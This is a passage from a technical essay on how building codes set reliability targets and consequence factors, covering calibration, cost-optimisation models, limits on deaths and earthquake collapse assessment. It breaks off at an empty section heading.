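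An assembly hall that doubled as an emergency centre would get both the 1.6 and 1.1 factors, and multiplying them would more than double the reduction in risk. Elms concluded that factors of 2.0 and 3.0 were too high, since it is hard to believe that any committee wanted a petrol store to be 167 times less likely to fail than an office. With the corrected coefficient, the implied reductions are larger still. Under the same rule, the American cut from 1.5 to 1.25 would more than triple the failure probability of a frame like Elms's, other things being equal.

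Elms then proposed his own factors. For buildings that must work straight after a major earthquake, he got 1.63, close to the code's 1.6. The match doesn't confirm the code's factor, because 1.63 follows from his decision that such buildings should be 25 times less likely to fail. He described his choices as arbitrary and said that a code committee should make them. His method turned a judgment about strength into one about probability, which is an improvement because people can argue more sensibly about probability, but someone still has to choose how unlikely failure should be.

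### Calibrating the central target

Codes had no formal reliability targets before 1970. Vrouwenvelder's *Target reliability in (building) codes of practice* (2023) starts its timeline with Ligtenberg's 1971 work at TNO, the Dutch research organisation. Scandinavian, German and American proposals followed, and targets entered the codes after about 1985.

Most committees set the target for an ordinary building by calibrating it to past practice. They took designs that the old rules allowed and engineers considered safe, calculated β for each, and adopted a typical value. They then adjusted the partial factors until new designs came close to that target. The following made-up example uses the lognormal formula, with a dispersion of 0.13 for strength.

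| Member | Dispersion of load | Strength-to-load ratio, old rules | β, old rules | Ratio needed for a β of 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor beam, mostly its own weight | 0.15 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Floor beam, mostly people and goods | 0.25 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Roof beam, mostly wind | 0.37 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.2 |

The average β under the old rules is about 3.0, so 3.0 becomes the target. The first beam gets lighter and the last gets heavier, but the average β hardly changes. The American calibration by Ellingwood, Galambos and colleagues, published in 1980, followed this approach, and its target for gravity loads was also 3.0. In a real example of this levelling, the β of the steel beam described earlier fell from 5.6 under the old rules to 3.5 under the new ones.

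Vrouwenvelder's list of early values includes a 1981 German study by König and Hosser with a β of 4.7 for one year and 3.8 for fifty years. The Eurocode recommends the same values for ordinary buildings. Other countries arrived at different numbers, such as 3.3 in Belgium in 1984 and 3.6 in the Netherlands in 1987. Calibration would produce some variation, since each country had its own old rules and assumptions about loads.

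The method depends on the old buildings having been about safe enough. Calgaro and Gulvanessian, two engineers who helped to draft EN 1990, state in *Management of reliability and risk in the Eurocode System* that the code's recommendations assume present risks from structural failure are reasonable. They cite a British death rate from structural failure of 0.14 per million people a year, compared with 300 for road accidents in America. These numbers are good evidence that the old rules were not too weak. They can't show whether the rules were stronger than necessary, and past practice may have been quite wasteful.

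A more serious limitation is that calibration can grade margins by consequence only if the old rules already did, and then it merely repeats an earlier committee's choice. Elms notes that the 1973 Blue Book made no allowance for the consequences of failure. Hospitals and offices with the same kind of frame therefore had the same earthquake margin, and calibrating to those designs would have set the same target for both.

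### Tenfold steps

According to Vrouwenvelder, the central value came from calibration, and the differences between classes came from economic and safety considerations. Two documents from 1978 show what the early grading looked like.

One source was a report by NKB, the Nordic committee on building regulations. Its yearly targets for the reliability index β depended on the consequences of failure and on how the structure would fail.

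| Consequences | Ductile failure, with reserve strength | Ductile failure, no reserve | Brittle failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less serious | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |
| Serious | 3.7 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Very serious | 4.2 | 4.7 | 5.2 |

The steps in β are 0.6 in one corner of the table and 0.5 elsewhere, but each one lowers the failure probability by a factor of ten, whether it goes from serious to very serious consequences or from a frame that bends to one that snaps. Failure probabilities of 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and so on down to 1 in 10 million correspond to β values of 3.09, 3.72, 4.26, 4.75 and 5.20.

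The Eurocode's one-year targets for its three reliability classes are 4.2, 4.7 and 5.2, the same as the Nordic column for brittle failure. This suggests that the European step of 0.5 is a tenfold step in yearly probability, converted to β and rounded. It would be surprising if separate calculations for different consequences and kinds of failure had all produced a factor of ten, though the round numbers don't rule out that a committee calculated the values and then rounded them.

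The European concrete committee, CEB, came closer to giving a reason in the other document, its Bulletin 124/125. As Calgaro and Gulvanessian report, the bulletin proposed failure probabilities over fifty years that ranged from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, with tenfold steps for the number of people in danger and for the economic loss. It also proposed that the failure probability should be less than an acceptable yearly risk to one person, taken as 1 in 100,000, multiplied by the structure's working life in years and divided by the average number of people in danger. For a building with a fifty-year working life, the limit is 1 in 20,000 with ten people in danger and 1 in 200,000 with 100.

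If everyone in danger would die, this rule keeps the expected number of deaths per structure constant. A person in a crowded hall is then much safer than a person alone in a workshop. Whether that is fair is debatable, but the increment follows from a stated principle and agrees with the bulletin's table. Between the lowest row, for fewer than 0.1 people in danger, and the highest, for more than 10, the number of people rises by a factor of 100 and the permitted probability falls by the same factor. The tenfold steps for economic loss are not based on any such rule.

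CEB left the table out of its 1990 model code because it was "too sensitive". Calgaro and Gulvanessian connect this with public perception, since a table of this kind implies that some number of deaths is acceptable. EN 1990 later described the consequences for its three classes in words, without head counts. It kept the steps but omitted the rule that might have explained one of them.

National codes disagreed on whether to vary the reliability target with the consequences of failure, and by how much. In a 2000 survey by an international association of structural engineers, which Vrouwenvelder presents, Germany, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States each had a single target, while Canada, China, Denmark and South Africa had ranges.

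### The American targets of 2010

The ASCE committee published its table of targets by risk category in 2010 as a benchmark for designs outside the ordinary rules. Codes had long allowed such designs if they were equally safe but, as Hamburger explained in Modern Steel Construction, no code defined "equally safe". Engineers had to decide arbitrarily what it meant, approvals were slow, and designers risked lawsuits.

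Hamburger states that these "never before formally published" figures had long been the notional basis of the load factors. This fits the history for Category II, since the β of 3.0 for gradual, local failure matches the calibrated target of 1980. The other columns are harder to explain this way. The factors on dead and live load do not vary by category, so a β of 3.5 for Category IV cannot have been their basis. Hamburger does not derive the differences between the columns in his article.

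All the β values in the table are multiples of 0.25. The American targets seem to have been chosen as round values of β, whereas the European ones seem to have been chosen as tenfold steps in probability.

A second table, for earthquakes, has different proportions again. Under the strongest shaking the code considers, it permits a 10 per cent chance of total or partial collapse in Categories I and II, 6 per cent in Category III and 3 per cent in Category IV. The importance factor of 1.5 was already in the 2005 edition, which predates these figures, so it cannot have come from the published 3 per cent target. It can still be tested against that target.

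## What theory says about how fast margins should grow

The committees chose most of their increments by judgment, but engineers can also calculate them. Extra strength costs money but lowers the expected cost of failure, so the best margin is the one at which the next bit of strength costs as much as it saves. How fast that margin should grow with the consequences of failure depends heavily on how quickly extreme loads become rarer as they get larger, and engineers often know very little about that.

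### The margin with the lowest total cost

Vrouwenvelder gives the simplest version. Let X be the margin, C₀ the cost of the structure without any margin, C₁ the cost of each unit of margin, C_f the cost of a failure, n the number of years the structure stands, and P the yearly probability of failure. Leaving out interest, the expected total cost is

C = C₀ + C₁X + nC_fP

He assumes that the probability falls exponentially with the margin, P = exp(−X/a), where a is the extra margin that divides the probability by about 2.7. The upper tail of the Gumbel distribution behaves in this way. The total cost is lowest where its derivative with respect to X is zero:

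C₁ − (nC_f/a) exp(−X/a) = 0

Solving this gives

P = aC₁/(nC_f) and X = a ln(nC_f/(aC₁))

The best failure probability is therefore inversely proportional to the cost of failure, and the margin grows with the logarithm of that cost. If failure would cost ten times as much, the probability should be a tenth as large, which takes an extra margin of 2.3a. At that probability, the expected cost of failures over the structure's life, nC_fP, equals aC₁, so it is the same for a barn and a concert hall if a unit of margin costs the same in both.

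Some loads have heavier tails, and their probability falls as a power of the margin, P = (b/X)^k, where b sets the scale. The condition for the lowest cost is then

C₁ = knC_f b^k / X^(k+1)

so X is proportional to C_f^(1/(k+1)). With k = 3, a failure that costs ten times as much calls for 10^(1/4), or about 1.78 times, the margin. The table compares the two tails, starting in both cases from a structure whose best failure probability is 1 in 10,000 a year.

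| Cost of failure | Margin, exponential tail | Failure probability, exponential tail | Margin, power law with k = 3 | Failure probability, power law with k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10 | 1.25 | 1 in 100,000 | 1.78 | 1 in 56,000 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 1 in 1 million | 3.2 | 1 in 320,000 |
| 1,000 | 1.75 | 1 in 10 million | 5.6 | 1 in 1.8 million |

Under the power law, the structure whose failure would cost more gets a much larger margin but still has a higher failure probability than under the exponential tail. Its expected loss also rises by the same factor as the margin, because beyond some point adding more margin costs more than the expected loss it prevents.

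A power law with k = 3 is realistic. It is equivalent to the rule in the new Eurocode 8 that the earthquake factor grows with the cube root of the return period. In a typical year the earthquake load is close to zero, so nearly all of a building's earthquake strength is margin. The hospital's factor of 1.5 is then optimal if its failure would do about five times as much harm as an ordinary building's, since 1.5⁴ is about 5. A factor of 1.25 corresponds to about 2.4 times the harm. These ratios seem low for a hospital that a whole town depends on, although they assume that extra strength costs the same in both buildings.

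Both derivations assume that each unit of margin costs the same. If total cost instead rises with the square of the margin, the exponent in the power-law case falls from 1/(k+1) to 1/(k+2), and a tenfold increase in consequence multiplies the required margin by 1.58 instead of 1.78.

### Interest, obsolescence and uncertainty

Rüdiger Rackwitz published a fuller model in 2002, which Köhler restates. The design parameter p is the ratio of typical strength to typical load, and each unit of it costs C_I. A failure costs the price of rebuilding plus H, which stands for all other losses. Buildings also become obsolete at a yearly rate ω, and someone then pays D to demolish each one and builds another. With a yearly interest rate γ, the expected total cost in present money is

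(C₀ + C_I p) + (C₀ + C_I p + H) P/γ + (C₀ + C_I p + D) ω/γ

Dividing by γ converts an endless series of yearly costs into a present value. When failures are rare and most of the construction cost is fixed, the lowest total cost comes approximately where

−dP/dp = C_I (γ + ω) / (C₀ + H)

The left side is the reduction in yearly failure probability from one more unit of strength. The demolition cost drops out because it doesn't depend on how strong the building is.

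The interest rate matters as much as the consequences of failure. Köhler puts society's rate at about 2 to 5 per cent, and private investors usually want a higher return. With a building life of 50 years, ω is 2 per cent. A developer who discounts at 8 per cent instead of 3 therefore doubles γ + ω from 5 to 10 per cent, which has the same effect on the design as halving the cost of failure. This is a good reason for a public body to set the target.

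This example applies the model to a steady load and an erratic one. Suppose that load and strength are lognormal, that γ + ω is 5 per cent, and that raising the strength by one typical yearly maximum load costs 1 per cent of the price of the building. For the steady load, the dispersion is 0.34, which combines the values of 0.15 for strength and 0.30 for load that Köhler uses in *Target Reliability II*, a set of course slides. For the erratic load, it is 0.70, because the load varies enormously, as earthquake loads do.

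| Combined dispersion | Total cost of failure, as a multiple of building cost | Best ratio of strength to load | β, one year | Yearly failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 1 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 1 in 6,800 |
| 0.34 | 10 | 4.0 | 4.2 | 1 in 65,000 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 8.9 | 3.1 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 0.70 | 10 | 13.1 | 3.7 | 1 in 8,500 |

When failure costs ten times as much, the building needs 20 per cent more strength against the steadier load and 48 per cent more against the erratic one. The lognormal tail lies between the exponential tail and the power law, and behaves more like a power law as the dispersion grows.

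The erratic load also has a lower target reliability, because each step in β takes more added strength. The best design against the erratic load is still about three times as strong as the best design against the steady one, so greater uncertainty justifies a larger margin as well as a lower β.

H is the weakest input. One way to estimate it, described by Köhler, is to work backwards from existing codes, assuming that present practice is optimal on average. This may be the best available method for some classes of structure, but like calibration, it can't show whether present practice is right.

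### The JCSS table of targets

The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS) used this kind of optimisation to produce a table of yearly targets, which also appears in the 2015 edition of ISO 2394, the international standard on structural reliability. JCSS sorts structures by the ratio ρ, the sum of construction and failure costs divided by the construction cost.

| Relative cost of safety | Minor consequences (ρ below 2) | Moderate consequences (ρ from 2 to 5) | Large consequences (ρ from 5 to 10) |
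|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 3.1 (1 in 1,000) | 3.3 (1 in 2,000) | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) |
| Normal | 3.7 (1 in 10,000) | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) |
| Small | 4.2 (1 in 100,000) | 4.4 (1 in 200,000) | 4.7 (1 in 1 million) |

The cost of safety affects the target failure probability more than the consequences do. Going from large to small costs divides the target by 100 in every column, while going from minor to large consequences divides it by only 10 or 20. Yet EN 1990 has no classes for this cost, as Köhler notes, even though it lists the expense of reducing risk among the things that should affect reliability. The Eurocode's one-year target for an ordinary building, a β of 4.7, is also well above the 4.2 in the middle of the JCSS table, and Köhler has found no document that explains how the committee derived the Eurocode value.

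The steps between columns do not follow the simple optimum closely. Since ρ runs from 1 to 10 across the whole table, the failure probability would fall by a factor of 10 at most if it were inversely proportional to ρ. At a normal cost of safety it falls by a factor of 20, with a factor of 10 between minor and moderate consequences alone. JCSS calls the values tentative and describes them as compatible with both calibration studies and cost-benefit analysis, so existing practice may have influenced them. In his slides, Köhler calls the classes coarse and says it is difficult to decide which one a structure belongs in.

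JCSS adjusts the targets in the direction that Rackwitz's model predicts. If the coefficient of variation of the load or the strength is above 40 per cent, as it is for many earthquakes and accidents, the designer should use a lower reliability class, because high reliability would be prohibitively expensive. If both are below 10 per cent, the designer should use a higher class, because it costs very little. Existing buildings get lower targets because strengthening them is expensive. The target can be half a class or a whole class lower for a structure that will stand for less than about ten years, because the extra strength has less time to pay for itself.

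The table also assumes, as Rackwitz's model does, that owners will rebuild or repair whatever fails. In that model, each failure costs another building plus H, and the new building then serves as the old one did. This assumption is reasonable for most structures, but not if a failure destroys something irreplaceable or makes the site unusable. The loss then includes all the benefits that the site would have provided in later years, so an estimate of H based on repairs and compensation is much too small.

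The table stops at a ρ of about 10. Above that, if the loss would also be large in absolute terms, JCSS recommends a full cost-benefit analysis, which might show that the structure should not be built. The absolute loss matters because a cheap structure, such as a temporary platform, can have a high ρ even if its failure would not cause a large loss.

The optimum gives the best margin for a structure that somebody has already decided to build. It leaves out the structure's benefits, so it makes sense to decide separately whether to build. With an exponential tail, the cost of safety grows so slowly that even very severe consequences seldom change that decision. With a power law and k = 3, consequences a thousand times as severe multiply both the spending on margin and the expected loss by 5.6, and the total can exceed what the structure is worth. JCSS doesn't derive its cut-off of 10, so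 the cut-off is best treated as a rough warning level.

### Rules for the number of deaths

These calculations can include deaths only if someone gives them a value in money. Several bodies have instead proposed rules that lower the tolerable failure probability directly as the number of people in danger rises. They have the form

P ≤ A / N^m

where N is the number of people and A is a constant. The exponent m determines how fast the tolerable probability falls.

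CIRIA, a British construction research association, published a rule in its Report 63 of 1977 that engineers usually quote with m = 1. The European concrete committee's 1978 bulletin uses the same principle. In Britain, *Robustness and provision against accidental actions*, a review of the building regulations, later drew on Report 63 for a proposed classification of buildings. In 1981 the Canadian engineer D. E. Allen proposed a rule in which the probability falls only with the square root of the number of people, so m = ½. He adjusted it for the type of activity and for how much warning a failure would give.

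The 1998 edition of ISO 2394 contained a steeper rule. *Risk Assessment and Risk Communication in Civil Engineering* (Vrouwenvelder, Holicky and colleagues, 2001) gives a range of 1 to 2 for m and 0.001 to 1 for A. *Human Safety Criteria for Risk-Based Structural Design* (Sykora, Holicky and colleagues, 2018) quotes the standard's example as A = 0.01 and m = 2. With those values, a failure that kills 10 people may have a probability of at most 1 in 10,000 a year.

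To compare only the exponents, suppose all three rules allow this probability for a building with 10 people in it, and a failure kills everyone inside. The table shows what each rule then requires for a building with 1,000 people. The last column uses the lognormal formula with a combined dispersion of 0.34.

| Rule | m | Tolerable yearly probability with 1,000 people | Expected deaths a year, compared with the building for 10 | Extra strength needed |
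|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen (1981) | ½ | 1 in 100,000 | 10 times as many | 20% |
| CIRIA 63 | 1 | 1 in 1 million | The same | 41% |
| ISO 2394:1998 example | 2 | 1 in 100 million | One hundredth | 89% |

The failure probabilities the rules allow differ by a factor of 1,000, but the strengths they require differ by much less, because a modest increase in strength greatly lowers the probability of failure. This depends on the load being fairly steady. With a dispersion of 0.70, the ISO example would require nearly four times the strength for 1,000 people, while Allen's rule would require about one and a half times.

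The constants matter too. Sykora and colleagues compare the ISO example with Trbojevic's rule for buildings, in which m = 1 and A = 0.00002. For 10 deaths, Trbojevic's limit is 1 in 500,000 a year, 50 times as strict as the ISO example. For 1,000 deaths, it is 1 in 50 million a year, and the ISO example is twice as strict. The rules differ partly because the ISO rule was meant for large groups of structures rather than single buildings. A limit on deaths is hard to interpret without knowing whether it covers a beam, a building or all the buildings in a country.

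### Whether large accidents deserve extra weight

With m = 1, a rule counts one accident that kills 1,000 people as equally bad as a hundred accidents that kill 10 each. A higher m expresses aversion to large accidents. In effect, the ISO example gives each death in an accident that kills 1,000 people a hundred times the weight of a death in one that kills 10.

Vrouwenvelder and colleagues offer three explanations for such aversion. One is economy of scale, since a single strengthened roof protects everyone under it. This is true, but the cost optimum already includes this effect. If the loss is proportional to the number of deaths, the optimum gives m = 1 for an exponential tail and m = k/(k+1), which is less than 1, for a power-law tail.

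The cost of strengthening usually also rises with the size of the building, which lowers the exponent further. If it rises in proportion to the number of people, the best failure probability does not fall, because C₁ and C_f grow together in the formula. If it rises with the square root of that number, an exponential tail gives Allen's rule. Economy of scale is therefore a reason to protect crowded buildings better, but it does not justify an exponent above 1.

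Another explanation is that the press and politicians react much more strongly to 100 deaths at once than to 100 separate deaths. The partial collapse of Ronan Point, a London tower block, in 1968 filled the news for days and changed building codes around the world. Car crashes that kill as many people seldom make more than minor national news. This explains why governments spend more on preventing disasters, but it is a weak justification, because the same money might save more lives on the roads.

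The best explanation is social disruption. A community can carry on after losing 1 per cent of its members but may fall apart after losing half, which harms the survivors too. The harm then grows faster than the number of deaths, which can justify a higher m. But this applies much more to a village below a dam than to a concert hall, because the 1,000 people in the hall come from all over a city that would survive their deaths.

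There is also little evidence that societies consistently want a steep rule. Sykora and colleagues refer to a "supposed" aversion to large accidents. They also describe safety targets that Diamantidis and colleagues derived from the accident records of Italian, Austrian and German railways, assuming that railways had been safe enough in recent decades. The targets allow one accident with about 3 deaths per billion train-kilometres, one with about 30 deaths per 10 billion, and one with about 300 deaths per 100 billion. For a 50-kilometre tunnel with 200 trains a day, this means roughly one accident in 300, 3,000 and 30,000 years, respectively. A tenfold rise in deaths cuts the tolerable frequency tenfold, so m is 1.

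Limits of this type can also be a poor guide to the expected number of deaths when one activity can cause accidents of many sizes. Regulators then usually apply the limit to the yearly probability of an accident with N or more deaths. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues give an example with A = 0.1 and m = 1. An activity that kills exactly 100 people once in 1,000 years is just within the limit and causes an average of 0.1 deaths a year. Another activity could be just within the limit at every possible number of deaths, and its average would be infinite. Capping the number of deaths at 5,000 reduces that average to about 0.9 a year, still about nine times the first activity's average.

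The evidence therefore supports starting with an exponent of m = 1 when the cost of strengthening is similar. Anyone who proposes a higher exponent should identify the harm that a large accident causes beyond the deaths.

### The cost of saving a life

The 2015 edition of ISO 2394 takes a different approach, in which society must keep adding strength as long as doing so saves lives at a price it can afford. Köhler writes the limit as

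−dP/dp ≤ C_I (γ + ω) / (W N)

where N is the expected number of deaths in a failure and W is the amount society is willing to pay to save one life. If the left side is larger, another unit of strength would save lives for less than W each, and the design is not yet acceptable.

W comes from the Life Quality Index, which combines a country's income per person, its life expectancy and the balance between work and leisure. At 3 per cent interest and 2008 incomes, W is about $2.8 million in the United States, $3.5 million in Norway, $0.7 million in Brazil and $48,000 in Mali. These amounts describe what an economy can spend on small reductions in risk, and Köhler stresses that they are not the value of a person's life. Even so, if strengthening cost the same in both countries and the tail were exponential, the limit would allow a building in Mali to be almost 60 times as likely to fail as one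 in the United States. Lower construction costs in Mali would reduce the gap.

Sykora and colleagues work through the ISO numbers for a failure that would kill 10 people, taking W as 5.1 million Swiss francs, interest as 3 per cent and obsolescence as 2 per cent. Where saving lives is cheap, the standard sets the limit on the right side of the formula at about 0.00003, which corresponds to a cost of 32,000 francs for raising the mean strength by one mean yearly load. The minimum one-year β is then 4.2, or a failure probability of about 1 in 77,000. If strengthening costs ten times as much, β falls by about 0.5, and if a hundred times as much, by more than 1.

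For 1,000 deaths instead of 10, the right side of the formula is a hundred times smaller. With an exponential tail, so is the tolerable probability, at about 1 in 7.7 million. CIRIA's rule scales the same way, but here the scaling follows from giving every life equal weight, and the limit adjusts when strengthening a large building costs more. Sykora and colleagues found that a rule with m = 2 for existing bridges required more reliability for large numbers of deaths than the ISO limit for new structures, although existing structures cost more to strengthen. They attribute the conflict mainly to the exponent. With m = 1, the bridge rule runs parallel to the ISO limit.

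The life-safety criterion sets a minimum, and the cost optimum can be stricter. Comparing Köhler's two formulas shows that the optimum is already safe enough if the total cost of failure, C₀ + H, is at least WN. With the American value of W and 10 deaths, that threshold is about $28 million. Below it, the life-safety minimum determines the design. Vrouwenvelder and colleagues argue that the optimisation should include a money value for deaths in any case, because leaving them out values them at zero.

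A limit based on total lives can still leave one person in great danger if protecting that person is expensive. Most schemes therefore also cap the risk to any individual, and Sykora and colleagues give a typical cap of 1 in a million per year. The cap is the same for a person alone in a workshop as for a person in a crowd, so it sets a basic level of protection but gives no reason to increase the margin from one class to the next.

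### An index for how far strength falls short

A recent proposal treats severity differently. Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025), in *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, object that β counts a slight overload and a huge one as the same failure. They take the average amount by which the load exceeds the strength in failures and divide it by the standard deviation of strength minus load. This gives the normalised shortfall, E. Their index, β_S, is the solution of

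φ(β_S)/Φ(−β_S) − β_S = E

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ the cumulative distribution. It equals the ordinary β if strength minus load follows a normal distribution, and a larger shortfall gives a lower β_S. In one of their simulations, two structures both fail with a probability of about 1 per cent, but the average shortfall is twice as large in one as in the other. The ordinary β is nearly identical for the two.

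This is useful information about loads, but it does not measure consequences as building codes define them. A barn and a hospital with the same loads and strengths have the same β_S, even though the hospital's collapse would endanger more people. The shortfall also does not determine how badly the structure will be damaged. A brittle connection can snap under a slight overload and bring down a roof, while a ductile frame may survive a larger one. The table of targets in ASCE 7 sets higher values for sudden and widespread failures, so the standard does distinguish these cases, contrary to what Leblouba and colleagues claim.

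The index also leaves out how often failures happen, although they present it as a combination of frequency and severity. In one of their examples, the structure has a failure probability of 6.4 per cent and a β_S of 2.72. In another, the probability is 0.009 per cent and β_S is only 1.28. Choosing by β_S alone would favour the structure that is about 700 times as likely to fail. They avoid this by requiring a design to meet the ordinary β target first, so the index is only a second check.

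Leblouba and colleagues present the example with a β_S of 1.28 as a realistic structural member, but they multiply the random loads by the design factors of 1.2 and 1.6 before comparing them with the strength. Real loads don't include those factors, and a rough calculation without them gives a failure probability hundreds of times lower.

The average shortfall may be more useful for choosing between the two growth rules. With an exponential tail, loads above a threshold exceed it by the same average amount, a, however high the threshold is. With a power law, the average excess grows with the threshold, and for k = 3 it is half the threshold. Engineers can estimate the average excess from records of large loads, without waiting for structures to fail. If it keeps rising as they raise the threshold, the margin should grow as a power of the consequences. A logarithmic rule would then leave too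 little margin in the structures whose failure would do the most harm.

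## What reliability calculations show about the factors

Engineers can check whether a factor that a committee chose by judgment is about right by calculating a structure's reliability with and without it, then comparing the difference with the code's targets. The Eurocode factor of 1.1 usually adds less reliability than the step between classes requires, and in the most extensive simulations the American earthquake factor of 1.5 also falls short. These results depend heavily on assumptions about loads and how buildings collapse, and changing those assumptions can affect the calculated reliability more than the factors do.

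### Ten per cent more load in the Eurocodes

EN 1990 sets a fifty-year target β of 3.8 for class CC2 and 4.3 for CC3, and its consequence factor makes design loads 10 per cent larger in CC3 than in CC2. In the base case used earlier, with a combined dispersion of 0.29, that much extra strength raises β by about 0.33. A structure that exactly met the CC2 target would therefore reach a β of 4.13, which is a failure probability of about 1 in 54,000 over fifty years, compared with about 1 in 120,000 at the CC3 target. If the load follows a Gumbel distribution, β rises by only 0.29.

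The factor that raises β by 0.5 is

exp(0.5 × V)

where V is the combined dispersion of load and strength. The base case needs 1.16, and a factor of 1.1 is enough only if V is 0.19 or less.

Köhler, Hingorani and Sørensen (2023), in *Reliability Level of the Second Generation of the Eurocodes*, list the dispersions that European code-writers now assume for common materials and loads. The table applies the lognormal formula to some of them. Each member in the table carries a single kind of load, so these are extreme cases, and most real members fall between the first row and the others.

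| Member and load | Combined dispersion | Rise in β from a factor of 1.1 | Factor needed to raise β by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete beam, its own weight | 0.14 | 0.68 | 1.07 |
| Steel beam, people and goods | 0.30 | 0.31 | 1.16 |
| Steel beam, wind | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1.17 |
| Steel beam, snow | 0.35 | 0.27 | 1.19 |
| Timber beam, snow | 0.41 | 0.23 | 1.23 |

A single factor therefore adds the most reliability to heavy concrete members and the least to light roofs. This is unfortunate because many CC3 halls have wide, light roofs on which snow and wind are the main loads.

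The factor of 0.9 for CC1 errs in the opposite direction, leaving farm stores and greenhouses a little safer than the code requires. It lowers β by about 0.36 in the base case, while the target is 0.5 lower. Between CC1 and CC3, the factors change β by about 0.7, but the targets differ by 1.0.

Whether a factor of 1.1 is too small depends on whether the step of 0.5 in β is right. In the JCSS table of targets, which is closer to a cost calculation, β rises by only 0.2 between structures with moderate and large consequences at a normal cost of safety. A factor of 1.1 achieves that rise for all the members above. Its shortfall against the step of 0.5 is a good reason to doubt that the factor and the target came from the same calculation, but it is weaker evidence that concert halls are unsafe.

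### How much reliability varies within one class

Köhler and colleagues also calculated how reliable ordinary Eurocode designs are in 810 design cases. The cases combined nine materials and types of failure with different proportions of permanent load and loads from wind, snow, people and goods. The results were weighted by how common each case is, and concrete beams and slabs in bending made up 40 per cent of the total weight.

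Each country can choose among three rules for combining the loads. The first applies the full partial factors to permanent and variable loads together. Under the second, the engineer checks two combinations, one with a reduced variable load and one with the permanent load reduced by 15 per cent, and uses whichever is worse. The third is like the second but omits the variable load from the first combination.

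| Load rule | Average β, 50 years | Standard deviation of β |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3.74 | 0.46 |
| Second | 3.51 | 0.39 |
| Third | 3.48 | 0.37 |

The average reliability index under the first rule is close to the target of 3.8. But individual designs that satisfy the same code for the same class of building range from 2.4 to 4.5, which correspond to failure probabilities of about 1 in 120 and 1 in 290,000. The standard deviation of 0.46 is nearly as large as the 0.5 step between classes, and larger than the 0.33 that the consequence factor adds in the base case.

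Suppose that β in CC3 varies as widely as in these cases, that its average is 0.33 higher than in CC2, and that both distributions are bell-shaped. A randomly chosen CC3 member would then have a lower β than a randomly chosen CC2 member about 31 per cent of the time. With the full step of 0.5, this would still happen 22 per cent of the time. The factor makes any given beam safer than it would be in CC2, but it is much less effective at making the members of important buildings safer than those of ordinary ones.

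A country's choice of load rule matters almost as much as the class. Moving from the first rule to the third lowers the average β by 0.26. Köhler and colleagues note that after about 20 years of use, nobody has reported higher failure rates in countries that chose the less demanding rules. This is reassuring about the general level of safety, but it is weak evidence about the difference between the rules, because accident records could hardly distinguish the failure probabilities involved. The average β values under the first and third rules correspond to roughly 1 in 11,000 and 1 in 4,000 over fifty years.

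Most of the variation comes from using one partial factor of 1.5 for every variable load. When Köhler and colleagues fitted separate factors for wind, for snow, and for people and goods, and lowered the factor on permanent loads to 1.19, the standard deviation fell from 0.46 to 0.24. Differences between materials account for most of what remained. In the same random comparison, the CC3 member would then have the lower β only about 17 per cent of the time, even with the consequence factor unchanged. A committee that wants important buildings to be reliably safer might therefore improve the ordinary load factors first.

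Reliability also varies with national design rules. *Reliability of structural members designed with the Eurocodes NDPs*, a study by Markova, Sousa and colleagues for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calculated β for beams, columns, slabs, ties and walls under the rules of 20 countries. At a typical ratio of variable to total load, β ranged from 2.9 for a steel-and-concrete slab under Latvian rules to 6.8 for a masonry wall under British rules. For members in homes, offices and other common buildings, β generally matched the recommended values.

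The shortfalls were mostly in places where crowds gather. Under some countries' rules, β was too low for steel members in concert halls and sports halls. It was also too low for composite members in those buildings and in theatres and churches, and for timber members in all of these and in other sports facilities. These are the buildings that consequence classes should protect best. Markova and colleagues point out that a whole structure is normally more reliable than one of its members, and they consider the overall level of reliability good. Even so, applying a factor of 1.1 to a floor that starts below the CC2 target may not raise it even to that target.

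### Extra margin in the load maps

Researchers disagree about whether the Eurocode factors for wind and snow are too low. Köhler and colleagues assume that the characteristic loads match the statistics exactly. In *A consistent approach to the calibration of partial factors*, Formichi, Landi and Croce (2025) found that the official wind and snow maps of several European countries give higher loads than the statistics justify. When they included this extra margin, the Eurocodes met their targets. Leaving it out made larger partial factors seem necessary, and those would waste material.

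For the steel beam under snow, a map that overstates the load by 20 per cent raises β by about 0.5, which is the full step between reliability classes. The two studies can both be right, because a country with accurate maps may need larger factors even if one with cautious maps doesn't. But a cautious map adds the same margin to a warehouse as to a concert hall. It can make both reliable enough without increasing the difference between them, so the objection remains that a factor of 1.1 is too small to produce a step of 0.5 in β.

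### Calculating the chance of collapse in an earthquake

Earthquake factors need a different test because, as Showalter and Hyde explain, ASCE 7 aims to prevent the whole building from collapsing in a very rare earthquake. An engineer can't calculate the risk of collapse from the strength of one beam, because a ductile building stays standing long after its first members have yielded.

The usual American method is FEMA P-695, named after a report by the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). Engineers design a set of typical buildings to the code and make a computer model of each. They subject each model to 22 pairs of recorded ground motions, increasing the strength of each record until the model collapses. Because the records differ, the model collapses at different strengths of shaking, and the engineers fit a lognormal curve to those strengths.

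Applied Technology Council's *Project Overview* defines the main result, the collapse margin ratio. It is the shaking at which half of the records bring the building down, divided by the shaking in the maximum considered earthquake, the strongest for which the code sets a target. Engineers adjust the ratio because very rare ground motions have an unusual mix of frequencies. With M for the adjusted ratio and D for the total dispersion, the probability of collapse in the maximum considered earthquake is

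P = Φ(−ln(M)/D)

This is the lognormal formula again, with ln(M)/D in place of β. The dispersion D includes the differences between ground motions and the uncertainty of the model. ASCE 7 uses a D of 0.6, which is much larger than the dispersion for most everyday loads. With that value, a 10 per cent chance of collapse corresponds to an M of 2.16.

These probabilities are conditional on the maximum considered earthquake occurring. ASCE 7 defines that earthquake so that, in most of the country, a standard building has a 1 per cent chance of collapse over 50 years from all earthquakes together.

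### Targets that match the factors

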